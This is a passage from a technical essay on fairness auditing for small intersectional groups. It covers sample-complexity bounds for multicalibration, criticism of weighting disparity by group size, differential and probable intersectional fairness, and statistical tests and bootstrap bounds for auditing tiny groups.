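where 1{prediction = v} is 1 for people who receive the prediction v and 0 for everyone else. The predictor's error is the largest value, over all groups, of the sum of |B(v, g)| over all predictions v. Because g(x) is inside the expectation and is zero for non-members, each error is automatically multiplied by the cell's size, much as in weighted disparity. A group with a share below ε always passes, since v − y cannot exceed 1 in absolute value.

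Calibration without groups takes a sample of order 1/ε², because a learner can estimate the overall share of people with label 1 and predict that number for everyone. A fixed number of groups is not much harder. The groups divide the population into at most 2^|G| parts, which is eight for three groups and about a million for twenty, and the learner can predict each part's average. With a sample of m people, the average for a part with population share p is off by about 1/√(pm), or √(p/m) after weighting by p. Over N parts these weighted errors add up to at most about √(N/m), so a sample of order 2^|G|/ε² is enough.

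If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the required sample is of order 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better in general. For ε = 0.01, that is a million people instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. By the same measure of error, the 2018 algorithm needs a sample of order 1/ε⁷, and algorithms from 2022 need one of order 1/ε⁴.

Haghtalab and colleagues' randomised predictor needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples, but their definition limits the error of each cell separately, while the definition used here adds the errors across predictions. If the weighted error in each cell can be up to 0.01, a group's total over 100 different predictions could be as large as 1.

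### Why the extra factor is unavoidable

The lower bound uses N equally common types of people, where N is 1/ε up to a logarithmic factor. The probability of label 1 rises across the types, and its value is known for the odd-numbered ones. For each even-numbered type, the probability is either the same as for the type before it or higher by an amount of order 1/N, and the learner has to find out which.

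The groups prevent errors from cancelling. A predictor that gives everyone the overall average is calibrated on the population, although its prediction is too high for types low on the staircase and too low for types high up. For any prediction v, a single cut-off on the staircase separates the types for which v is too high from those for which it is too low. The paper constructs a collection of order log⁴ N groups that can approximate every such cut-off when added and subtracted with suitable weights. The average distance between predicted and true probabilities is then at most of order log N times the multicalibration error.

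A well-calibrated predictor must therefore be accurate enough to reveal which steps are raised. The proof uses only patterns of raised steps that differ in many places, so small errors cannot make one pattern look like another. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by 1/N requires on the order of N² people of that type, so N types require on the order of N³ people in total, or about 1/ε³. Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of identifying a hidden pattern to the information in the data, makes this argument rigorous.

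The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows as ε shrinks, but it doesn't give that amount for any practical ε. With the constants in the proof and true probabilities between ¼ and ¾, the argument applies only to errors of about two millionths or less.

Weighting groups by size cannot remove the need for extra data. The groups in the construction typically contain about half the population, so weighting changes their errors by a factor of only about two. The learner needs more data because it must learn roughly 1/ε separate probabilities accurately. Statistical parity does not require learning these probabilities, since a learner can always satisfy it by accepting everyone.

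As with weighted disparity, limiting the error within every 1% group to 0.05 requires a weighted error of at most 0.0005, which makes 1/ε³ equal to 8 billion. That many people are enough, up to constants and logarithms, but may not be necessary. If the staircase occurs only inside one 1% group, the same lower-bound argument requires on the order of 8,000 members of that group, or 800,000 people in total. The number needed to protect all such groups is therefore between 800,000 and 8 billion.

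### Learning from one person at a time

The matching upper bound comes from online prediction, in which a forecaster predicts a probability for each person in turn, seeing that person's label before moving to the next. Noarov and colleagues published an algorithm in 2025 that chooses its predictions from K evenly spaced values. After m people, its weighted error on every group is at most about 1/K + √(K/m), up to logarithmic factors.

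To turn this into a predictor for new people, the learner runs the forecaster on the sample and keeps the rule it used at each of the m steps. The final predictor picks one of these rules at random for each new person. The forecaster fixed each rule before seeing the person it was scored on, so each score is an unbiased test of that rule.

The proof still has to cover all groups and predictions at once. A sum of K absolute values equals the largest of the 2^K sums obtained by giving each term a plus or minus sign. A union bound over these sign patterns and all groups adds an error of order

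√( (K + ln|G|) / m ).

Rounding probabilities to K values can change them by up to 1/(2K), so K has to be about 1/ε. Setting √(K/m) equal to ε then gives m = K/ε², or about 1/ε³.

The same union bound gives the sample size needed to measure the weighted error of a predictor that someone else has built. With 1,024 groups, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 340,000 people if the predictor uses ten different values, and about 1.6 million if it uses 100. An auditor therefore needs fewer people when the predictor uses fewer values, but a learner may need many values to make the error small.

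Picking a rule at random can give two identical people different predictions, which also makes the predictor harder to audit. Noarov and Roth (2026) show in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* why the randomness is hard to remove. Suppose half the population always has label 0 and the other half always has label 1. The predictor gives people in the label-0 half a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and of 2/3 otherwise. For the other half it reverses these probabilities. A third of the people who receive 1/3 then have label 1, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if it must give everyone in the same half the same prediction, either 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

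The problem arises only for types common enough that one unlucky choice matters. For very rare types, the learner can toss the coins in advance, because the errors average out over many types. For common types, it can estimate the label frequency directly. Noarov and Roth handle everything in between by computing a confidence interval for each type and allowing only predictions near that interval, so the predictions vary less as a type becomes more common. Their deterministic predictor needs a sample of order

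1/ε³ + ln|G|/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, so randomness is not necessary after all. The number of groups hardly matters here. For ε = 0.01, going from 1,024 groups to a million raises the total from about 1.07 million to 1.14 million, ignoring constants.

### Weaker and stronger requirements

Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than calibration on every group. The predictor must be calibrated on the whole population, and within each group its average prediction must match the share with label 1. The predictor in the table at the start meets both conditions exactly, although its predictions reveal nothing about members of g. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that it requires a sample of order ln|G|/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2), up to logarithms. For 1,024 groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 170,000 people, ignoring constants. Randomness does reduce the sample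 size here, since a deterministic predictor needs about 480,000 people by the same calculation.

Some applications need more than a probability. A hospital planning its capacity may want to predict the mean, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of a patient's length of stay. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study predicting k such properties together, where k is at least 2 (3 in the hospital example) and the properties are ordered so that each is defined relative to the earlier ones.

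The properties have to be predicted together because some cannot be calibrated alone. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. Within each half the variance is zero, so a calibrated predictor of variance must output zero for everyone. But the variance among all patients who receive that prediction is ¼. Predicting the mean as well solves this because it puts the two halves in different cells.

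The required sample is of order 1/ε^(k+2), up to logarithms, if the number of groups grows no faster than a power of 1/ε and certain regularity conditions hold, as they do in this example. Each of the k properties has about 1/ε possible values, so there are about 1/ε^k combinations, and this number replaces K in √(K/m). Ignoring constants, the mean and variance together require a sample of 10,000 people at ε = 0.1 and 100 million at ε = 0.01. Adding skewness raises these to 100,000 and 10 billion.

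## Does weighting by size lower the standard for minorities?

Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of a majority group and 10% of a minority. In *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) keep these rates fixed and vary the minority's share of the population, p. The overall acceptance rate is 0.8 − 0.7p, so the minority's disparity is 0.7(1 − p) and its weighted disparity is 0.7p(1 − p).

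| Minority's share | Disparity | Weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.112 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.007 |

As the minority shrinks from half the population to 1%, its disparity doubles but its weighted disparity falls by a factor of 25. With γ = 0.02, the classifier passes once the minority's share drops below about 3%, although neither group's acceptance rate has changed.

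Foulds and colleagues object that weighting by size discounts minorities specifically. They derive five criteria for a fairness definition from intersectionality, a theory Kimberlé Crenshaw named in the 1980s. It holds that racism and sexism together harm black women in ways that neither explains alone. Size weighting fails one of the criteria, that a definition should protect minority groups. In the Adult census data, they found that a group's weighted disparity tends to rise with its size, so a small group will rarely be the worst case that decides whether a classifier passes.

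The weight can also change which group looks worst off. Foulds and colleagues give invented admissions figures for a university with an overall admission rate of 80.3%. The disparities below are calculated from those figures.

| Group | Applicants | Admitted | Disparity | Weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1, gender A | 87 | 93.1% | 0.128 | 0.016 |
| Race 1, gender B | 270 | 86.7% | 0.064 | 0.025 |
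| Race 2, gender A | 263 | 73.0% | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Race 2, gender B | 80 | 68.8% | 0.115 | 0.013 |

The group with the lowest admission rate, which has 80 applicants, has the smallest weighted disparity of the four, so an auditor who ranked groups this way would look at it last. Sampling error provides some justification, since a rate estimated from 80 applicants is accurate only to within about 15 percentage points, compared with 8 points for 263 applicants. But relative to these margins, the evidence of a disparity is almost as strong for the group of 80 as for the group of 263, even though the smaller group's weighted disparity is only half as large.

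### Differential fairness

Foulds and colleagues propose to compare groups by ratios, without any weight. A classifier is differentially fair at level η (the paper writes ε) if, for every pair of full intersections g and g′ and for both decisions y,

e^(−η) ≤ P(D = y | g) / P(D = y | g′) ≤ e^η.

This extends the "80% rule", a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to η = 0.22. In the example with the shrinking minority, the ratio of acceptance rates is 8 and η is 2.08, whatever the minority's share.

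Differential fairness also compares rejection rates, which can make it much stricter than the 80% rule. If a classifier accepts 99% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.91, which passes the 80% rule, but members of the second group are ten times as likely to be rejected.

A limit on unweighted disparity that holds for all full intersections also holds for broader groups such as "women", but a limit on weighted disparity may not. At the university, race 2 as a whole has a weighted disparity of 0.041, more than any of the four intersections. On the COMPAS data, Foulds and colleagues measured 0.066 for gender alone but 0.060 for race and gender combined. An auditor who uses size weighting therefore has to include the broader groups in the collection.

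To test how the definition affects training, Foulds and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty on either weighted disparity or η. The table gives results for the networks' actual decisions, with η converted to a ratio.

| Data and penalty | Accuracy | Largest weighted disparity | Largest ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 83.9% | 0.040 | 8.3 |
| Adult, weighted disparity | 83.5% | 0.017 | 6.3 |
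| Adult, ratios | 81.1% | 0.003 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS, none | 70.0% | 0.062 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS, weighted disparity | 69.0% | 0.017 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS, ratios | 68.6% | 0.015 | 1.2 |

The comparison is clearer on COMPAS, where the two penalties led to similar accuracy and similar weighted disparity, but only the penalty on ratios brought the groups' rates close together. On Adult, the ratio penalty reduced accuracy more and still left one group five times as likely as another to receive some decision.

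Without weighting by size, each group needs its own data. Foulds and colleagues prove a uniform convergence bound for each group in which the sample size is the number of people drawn from that group. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Fairness*, a later version of the work, call this requirement "the price of removing the minority-biasing term". They consider it acceptable because they envisage two to five protected attributes, or roughly 4 to 32 groups.

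The theorem bounds the error in a rate, so it understates how many sampled members are needed to estimate a ratio of rates accurately. Ratios are sensitive to small errors when the rates are small. By the normal approximation, estimating a group's acceptance rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 380 sampled members if the rate is 50%, but about 7,300 if it is 5%. If the classifier accepted none of a group's sampled members, the estimated ratio is zero or infinite.

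To avoid infinite ratios, Foulds and colleagues add a constant to the counts of accepted and rejected people in every group. With a constant of 1, a group with no sampled members gets an estimated acceptance rate of 50%. If the other groups' rates are near 50%, this estimate hides the disparity when the classifier always rejects the unsampled group. If the other groups' rates are near 5%, the estimate creates a tenfold disparity that may not exist.

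Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, tested such estimates on 1990 US census data with eight protected attributes. In samples of 2,000 people, the estimate depended mostly on the added constant and hardly at all on how unfair the classifier was.

### Does the weight at least count the people affected?

In a population of N people, bringing group g to the current overall rate would require changing N·α(g)·β(g) decisions about its members. In a city of 100,000, the classifier from the first example would need about 17,500 changes if the minority made up half the population, and about 690 if it made up 1%. On this reading, the weight measures how many people a disparity affects.

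Foulds and colleagues connect weighting by group size to total utilitarianism, which can justify helping a large group at the expense of a small one if total welfare rises. They object that total welfare can be high while many people are badly off. They still accept subgroup fairness as a valid notion and argue only that it leaves out part of what intersectional feminists mean by fairness.

Another problem with the utilitarian defence is that γ-subgroup fairness limits unfairness in each group separately rather than in total. The result can therefore be the same whether one group is treated badly or fifty groups of the same size are. Molina and Loiseau illustrate this with 991 groups, one containing 1% of the population and the other 990 containing 0.1% each. The classifier accepts everyone in the largest group. In one scenario it accepts half of each small group, and in another it accepts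 everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495.

The largest weighted disparity is 0.00495 in both scenarios, because the 1% group determines it. Yet for 99% of the population, disparity is about 100 times higher in the second scenario. Molina and Loiseau conclude that a limit on weighted disparity is hard for a decision maker to use, because they cannot tell from it how many people receive what treatment.

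Their example depends on checking only the 991 small groups. The union of the 495 rejected groups has 49.5% of the population and a disparity of 0.505, so its weighted disparity is 0.25, the largest possible value. If the collection G also contains this union, the classifier fails for any γ below 0.25. The union will be in G if the rejected groups share a recorded attribute or fall on one side of a linear threshold, but if they have nothing in common, the objection stands.

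### Limiting the share of people who face a large disparity

Molina and Loiseau propose probable intersectional fairness. Its simplest version requires that at most a share q of the population belong to groups whose disparity exceeds a threshold t (they write q as δ and t as ε). With q = 1%, the classifier in the first scenario satisfies this for t = 0.005, but the classifier in the second needs t = 0.505. The paper prints q as 0.99 in both cases, but it should be 0.01.

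This is easier to explain to a decision maker, but it does not protect the smallest groups. A classifier can reject every member of a group that makes up less than q of the population, provided it treats nearly everyone else alike. Molina and Loiseau accept this, suggesting that an algorithm which discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent, and that it may be possible to compensate the few people affected. Lowering q towards zero protects smaller groups, but it also brings the requirement closer to the unweighted one, which no sample can verify when groups can be arbitrarily small.

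The paper's main definition has a more serious weakness. It picks a decision at random, draws two people who received that decision, and compares how often their groups receive it. This measures no unfairness in the gerrymandered classifier that accepts only black men and white women, because any two accepted people come from groups with a 100% acceptance rate and any two rejected people come from groups with a 100% rejection rate. If the classifier instead accepts 99% of the favoured groups and 1% of the others, only 2% of pairs reveal a difference, so it passes at q = 2% with t = 0. The version that compares each group with the overall rate avoids this problem, because everyone then faces a disparity of about 0.5.

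Estimating the share of people who face a large disparity still requires a good estimate of each group's rate. If a classifier tossed a fair coin for each person in the earlier sample, which has ten people in each of 1,024 groups, about a third of the people would appear to face a disparity above 0.1, although nobody actually does.

Molina and Loiseau get around this by bounding the main version with quantities they can estimate from the whole sample. Their bound is the sum of the disparities for single attributes, measured as logarithms of ratios, and a penalty for dependence between the attributes. The penalty is 2√2·s*/√q, where s* measures how much that dependence varies across people. If s* is 0.1, the penalty alone allows one group's rate to be 2.4 times another's at q = 10%, and 17 times at q = 1%. They acknowledge that their bounds are not very effective, and their experiments used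 q = 10%.

### Three tests for a metric

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any solution to the problem of small intersections: minimal justice, consistent conceptualisation and incentive compatibility.

Minimal justice concerns whether small groups get any protection. Size weighting does badly by this standard, because a model can treat groups below a certain size in any way and still pass. One reply is that no method could verify fairness for such groups. That explains why there is no guarantee for them, but passing is still not evidence that they are treated fairly.

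Consistent conceptualisation concerns whether fairness means the same thing for every group. A single γ allows a group with 10% of the population five times the disparity of a group with 50%. The result also depends on how finely people are divided into groups. If a group with 10% of the population and a disparity of 0.3 is split into ten equal parts that the classifier treats alike, the weighted disparity of each part is 0.003 instead of 0.03. The broader group can stay in the collection alongside its parts. One can also argue that the number of people affected is itself a consistent concept, though it differs from how a group's members are treated, which is what statistical parity compares.

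Incentive compatibility concerns whether a metric rewards poor data collection. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and a classifier accepts none of its members but 87.5% of everyone else, so that it accepts 70% overall. The group's weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (Himmelreich and colleagues print this product as 0.014 in their worked example.) Now suppose the company collects so little data on the group that its members make up only 2% of the sample. The measured overall rate rises to 85.75%, and the measured weighted disparity falls to 0.8575 × 0.02 ≈ 0.017. The classifier now passes at γ = 0.02, although its decisions have not changed.

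This incentive arises when someone computes α(g) from a sample that underrepresents the group. The definition does not create it, because Kearns and colleagues define α(g) as a share of the population, and their theorem assumes a random sample, in which measured shares are close to true ones.

Fixing α at the known population share removes most of the problem, provided the auditor also corrects the overall acceptance rate. With α = 0.2 but the uncorrected overall rate, the weighted disparity would be 0.17, which is too high. Weighting the two groups' acceptance rates by their population shares brings the overall rate back to 70% and the weighted disparity to its correct value of 0.14. The company can then no longer lower the expected result by collecting less data on the group.

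Sampling noise can still hide a violation. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and the classifier accepts 35% of the group and 50% of the population, so the true weighted disparity is 0.03. The auditor reports a violation only when the data show at 95% confidence that the disparity exceeds 0.02. With 1,000 sampled members of the group, the auditor will detect the violation about 95% of the time. With 50, the chance is below 20%, even if the auditor knows the group's share of the population (α) and the overall acceptance rate exactly.

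Population shares may also be hard to find. A lender, for example, needs the shares among its applicants, which a census does not give. For false positive rates, the auditor would also need to know how common true label 0 is in each group.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Whether a company gains from collecting less data depends on what the auditor assumes when the evidence is weak. Himmelreich and colleagues sketch an optimistic and a pessimistic metric, both based on simple hypothesis tests. An auditor using the optimistic metric presumes that the classifier treats a group fairly until the data show otherwise, while one using the pessimistic metric presumes unfairness until the data rule it out.

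Suppose there are 1,024 groups, the permitted disparity is 0.05, the overall acceptance rate is 50%, and the margins come from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. An optimistic auditor needs about 27 sampled members of a group to show that a classifier that rejects the whole group is unfair. A pessimistic auditor needs at least the 2,124 members calculated earlier to clear a group, even if the group's measured disparity is zero.

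With only ten members of each group in the sample, the optimistic metric passes every group and the pessimistic one fails every group, however the classifier treats them. The optimistic metric is easy to satisfy, but it rewards companies for not collecting data, since a company with no data on a group cannot fail on that group. The pessimistic metric gives the owner of a fair classifier a reason to collect more data, but a company with few customers from a group may never be able to collect enough.

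### How far the statistical defence goes

Kearns and colleagues introduced the weight for estimation, and their argument does not imply that a small group's treatment matters less. Some allowance for small samples is unavoidable, because a group with only a few sampled members may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large its measured disparity (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). Other methods treat small groups more harshly than weighting by size does. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), for example, concentrates on groups whose sample size exceeds a threshold.

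The critics' alternatives also involve compromises. Differential fairness is practical only for a few attributes, and probable intersectional fairness gives no guarantee for a share q of the population. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, warn that considering only groups that are convenient to handle risks repeating the gerrymandering these definitions were meant to prevent. They want the people affected to have a say in the choice, which seems right, since no theorem can determine which groups to leave out.

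But sampling noise does not justify weighting by full group size, because square-root weighting already compensates for it. Loosening the standard for small groups any further needs another justification, such as the number of people affected or the convenience of a short proof.

The weight still applies when an auditor has records of every decision about every person. With no sampling uncertainty left, it can only express a judgement about which disparities to tolerate.

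The defence therefore works for a certificate about the population as a whole. If a classifier passes at γ = 0.02 in a city of one million, changing at most 20,000 decisions would bring any one group in the collection to the overall acceptance rate, which is a meaningful limit on the scale of any one disparity. The defence fails if the city presents the certificate as a promise to each group, because a community of 10,000 people could have every application rejected and the classifier would still pass.

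## What can an auditor conclude about a group too small for a guarantee?

Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but none of the 30 sampled members of a group. If it accepted the group's members at the overall rate, it would reject all 30 in about one sample in a billion. The auditor can conclude that the classifier disadvantages the group, although 30 people are far too few for a useful uniform guarantee. If the classifier had accepted ten of the 30, the evidence would be much weaker.

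### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tests whether a group's acceptance rate differs from the rate among everyone else. The disparity β(g) equals this gap times 1 − α(g), so the two are almost the same for a small group. The method counts accepted and rejected people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which relies on a normal approximation. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian interval.

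The Wald test divides the measured gap by its standard error,

√( r_g(1 − r_g)/n_g + r_c(1 − r_c)/n_c ),

where r_g and n_g are the group's acceptance rate and count, and r_c and n_c are those of everyone else. Suppose the classifier accepts 160 of a group's 400 members and 4,800 of the other 9,600 people. The gap is −0.10 and its standard error is 0.025, so the 95% interval runs from −0.149 to −0.051. Since it excludes zero, the auditor rejects the hypothesis of equal rates.

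The Bayesian test starts from a flat prior, which treats all combinations of the four population shares as equally likely. Adding the observed counts to this prior gives a Dirichlet distribution over the shares. The method draws many sets of shares from this distribution, computes the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. The group's own rate then follows a beta distribution with parameters (accepted + 1) and (rejected + 1).

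If the classifier accepts two of a group's ten members, the Bayesian interval for the group's acceptance rate is 6% to 52%. That includes an overall rate of 50%, so the test finds no significant difference. The normal approximation would give −5% to 45% and wrongly treat the difference as significant. If each member independently had a 50% chance of acceptance, the normal test would wrongly flag a group of ten 11% of the time, and the Bayesian test 2% of the time.

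The two intervals converge as groups grow. These examples come from the Adult census data:

| Group | Members | Wald interval for the gap | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other race, under 18, female | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander, over 65, male | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White, over 65, female | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
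| Black | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The Wald interval for the group of two has almost no width because the classifier rejected both members. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples with replacement from the data, gives the same interval here because every resample contains two rejected people.

The Bayesian test can also be unreliable in tiny groups. Its intervals are calibrated on average over the rates that the prior allows, not for each rate, although the paper describes them as calibrated for any sample size. If a classifier accepts 90% of everyone and rejects the only sampled member of a group, the interval for that group's rate ends at 84%, so the test reports a violation. A perfectly fair classifier would produce this result 10% of the time. An exact binomial test would not report a violation here, since one rejection has a p-value of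 0.1.

### The smallest disparity a group can reveal

The resolution limit of the size-adaptive test is the smallest measured disparity that would be significant in a group of a given size. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of group sizes at which no result could be significant. The table shows the limits for detecting a disadvantage at the 5% level. The second column and the figure of 35 come from the paper on the size-adaptive test. The other values follow from the same beta distribution, if the rate among everyone else is known precisely.

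| Overall acceptance rate | Rejections needed in a group of 10 | Smallest group that can show a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 3 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 10% | impossible | 35 |

At an overall rate of 50%, a group of ten must therefore have a measured disparity of at least 40 percentage points for the test to detect it. The test still misses a true disparity of that size about a quarter of the time, because the classifier may happen to accept two or more of the ten. It misses a true disparity of 20 points about 85% of the time.

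The researchers trained classifiers on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the gap. For some small COMPAS groups, the gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but the test's intervals included zero. For another, the gap exceeded the threshold in about half the splits, while the test consistently found no violation. On Adult, the test also detected gaps below 0.1 in a large group, because any non-zero gap becomes significant with enough data. An auditor may be willing to tolerate a gap that small, so missing it is not necessarily a failure of the threshold.

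No single threshold on weighted disparity reproduced the test's results either. This is expected because significance depends roughly on disparity times the square root of group size, whereas weighted disparity multiplies disparity by group size itself.

### "Not detected" and "shown to be small"

Return to the group of 30, with an overall acceptance rate of 50%. The table gives the Bayesian interval for three possible results.

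| Accepted | Measured disparity | 95% interval for the group's rate | Disparity detected? | Largest disparity in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 0 points | 33% to 67% | No | 17 points |
| 10 of 30 | 17 points | 19% to 51% | No | 31 points |
| 5 of 30 | 33 points | 7% to 34% | Yes | 43 points |

The first two results count as "no disparity detected", but neither shows that the disparity is small. If the classifier's true acceptance rate for the group were 35%, the test would miss this 15-point disparity 64% of the time.

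To show that a disparity is below five points, an auditor needs the whole interval to lie between 45% and 55%. No result from 30 people can meet this condition. By the normal approximation, the group needs about 384 members even if the classifier accepts exactly half of them. For an 80% chance of clearing a perfectly fair classifier, the auditor needs about 1,050. The choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic metric determines how groups with inconclusive results are treated, but it does not change the evidence.

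An audit report should therefore give the interval as well as the verdict. A verdict of "no significant disparity" could easily reassure the group's members, but an interval of "between 19% and 51%" would show them that severe discrimination remains possible.

### The worst of many noisy groups

Auditors often summarise many groups by reporting the largest disparity. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that this number is too high on average. Noise already inflates each group's measured disparity, and taking the maximum then selects a group with an unusually large error.

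Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in every group, and an auditor tests it on 5,000 people. If they are split evenly into 100 language groups, the largest measured gap from the average accuracy will be about 15 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. If the same people are split evenly into ten age groups, the largest gap will be about three points. The auditor might conclude that the classifier discriminates more by language than by age, even though the difference arises only because there are more language groups.

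The bias is easiest to correct if the auditor measures the variance of the groups' rates instead of the largest gap. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance. In the example with 100 groups, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The auditor can estimate the sampling variance from the data and subtract it from the measured variance.

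A bootstrap interval for the variance across groups needs a second correction, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. In the same example, the variance in a bootstrap sample averages about 0.0063, although the true value is zero. When Lum and colleagues subtracted only the ordinary sampling variance, none of the 1,000 simulated 95% intervals contained zero. After they also subtracted the noise from resampling, 99.7% did. When the groups really differed, intervals with both corrections contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

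They then trained a classifier on the Adult dataset and compared true positive rates across race and age. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between groups, but the corrected ones included zero. This does not show that the classifier treats the groups equally, because the variance gives every group the same weight, and noise from the smallest groups (one held 0.1% of the test data) can hide a real difference between larger ones. The variance also cannot identify a badly treated group.

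### What correction for multiple tests costs

An auditor who wants to name the badly treated groups has to test each one, and some tests will give false alarms. The size-adaptive method does not correct for these false alarms. On Adult, it tested at most 89 groups per split, so a perfectly fair classifier would produce about four false alarms per split if each test had a 5% error rate. The method reported 1,097 violations over 20 splits, about 55 per split. Chance cannot explain most of these violations, but it may explain some in small groups.

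The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which applies the union bound to the tests. With 1,024 groups and an overall acceptance rate of 50%, it raises the minimum group size for detecting a disadvantage from 5 members to 15. At an acceptance rate of 10%, it raises the minimum from 35 to 100.

Cherian and Candès use a less demanding standard for flagging groups. They limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate of fairness. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k times the permitted rate divided by the number of groups, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values.

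Controlling the false discovery rate can help an auditor detect unfair treatment of small groups if a classifier treats many of them badly. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a group of ten whose members are all rejected has a one-sided p-value of 1/1,024. With 1,024 groups, Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of about 0.00005, which no group of ten can reach at that acceptance rate. With a permitted false discovery rate of 10%, Benjamini–Hochberg flags the group if at least ten of the 1,024 groups have p-values of 1/1,024 or lower.

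The auditor should use exact p-values for groups this small. Cherian and Candès calculate p-values from a normal approximation and a bootstrap estimate of the spread, and that estimate falls to zero when every member of a group receives the same decision. Their theorem excludes this case by requiring group sizes and variances to stay away from zero.

On COMPAS, their search for high false positive rates flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Their search for groups in which a high-risk label was less often correct flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

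### Simultaneous bounds from the bootstrap

To certify that disparities are small, Cherian and Candès need bounds that hold for all groups at once. One common margin would be useless, because it would have to be wide enough for the smallest group. Their basic method instead works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample and measure how far each group's disparity moves from its value in the original data.
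2. Multiply each movement by the group's share of the original sample and by its share of the bootstrap sample.
3. Record the largest result over all groups.
4. Repeat many times, and let t be the value that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Give each group a margin of t/α², where α is its measured share.

Because the method takes the maximum from the data, it accounts for overlap between groups, which Bonferroni's correction ignores. As the sample grows, the probability that the bounds hold approaches the intended level if the collection of groups has finite VC dimension.

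The basic margins grow too fast as groups shrink. A 10% group gets a margin 25 times as wide as a 50% group, although its sampling noise is only about 2.2 times as large. Cherian and Candès therefore rescale the movements so that, for every group above a chosen size, the margin is proportional to 1/√α, as the sampling noise is. Below that size, the margin still grows in proportion to 1/α². If the cut-off is 1% and a group of that size has a margin of ±0.15, a group half as large has a margin of ±0.60.

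One simulation tested bounds on prediction error over many overlapping intervals of a single variable, with the aim that all the bounds would hold in 90% of trials. With 1,600 records, the rescaled bounds all held in 88% of trials, and the method certified 74% of the intervals whose error was truly below the limit, compared with 38% for the basic version. With 100 records, the rescaled method's coverage fell to 84% and it certified only 15% of those intervals.

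For false positive rates, a lack of labels may limit the audit more than a lack of people. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that uses calibrated estimates of missing labels to combine labelled and unlabelled records. The method cannot help with acceptance rates, because calculating them requires no labels.

### Constraining only sets that are large enough

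A developer can also avoid imposing constraints the data cannot support. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* proposes subgroup-subset fairness, which compares the distribution of predictions inside each chosen set of people with the distribution outside it. A set can be any union of full intersections. The paper includes all intersections above a minimum size, along with the groups defined by one or two attributes.

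During training, an adversary tries to infer from the classifier's predictions which sets a person belongs to. It assigns a weight to each set and uses one function to predict the weighted combination of memberships, so a single adversary is enough for any number of sets. The better it predicts this combination, the larger the penalty on the classifier.

The Communities data show why such a restriction is necessary. Eighteen binary attributes allow 262,144 intersections, of which 1,180 occur among the 1,994 records. Only five of these contain more than 1% of the records. The other 1,175 are protected only through the larger sets that contain them.

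That protection can fail completely. Suppose ten binary attributes are independent and evenly split, and a classifier accepts everyone who has an even number of them. Any group defined by nine or fewer of the attributes has an acceptance rate of 50%, but a group defined by all ten has a rate of either 0% or 100%. Each of these ten-attribute groups contains only about 0.1% of the population, so a 1% cut-off excludes them all.

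A 1% cut-off also does not guarantee fairness for the sets it includes. The paper's theorem bounds the estimation error by a term of order 1/√n_W, where n_W is the smallest number of people inside or outside any chosen set. With about 1,000 training records and 650 sets, this term exceeds 1 unless every set contains at least 113 records, but the cut-off admits sets of about ten.

On the Communities dataset, the method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and single-attribute fairness than the algorithm of Kearns and colleagues. However, the experiments measured subgroup fairness by weighted disparity, which is a poor measure of how tiny groups are treated. In a separate analysis by group size, the method remained fair to large groups but did not reliably protect small ones, even when the researchers lowered the cut-off.

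### Audits that must survive a model update

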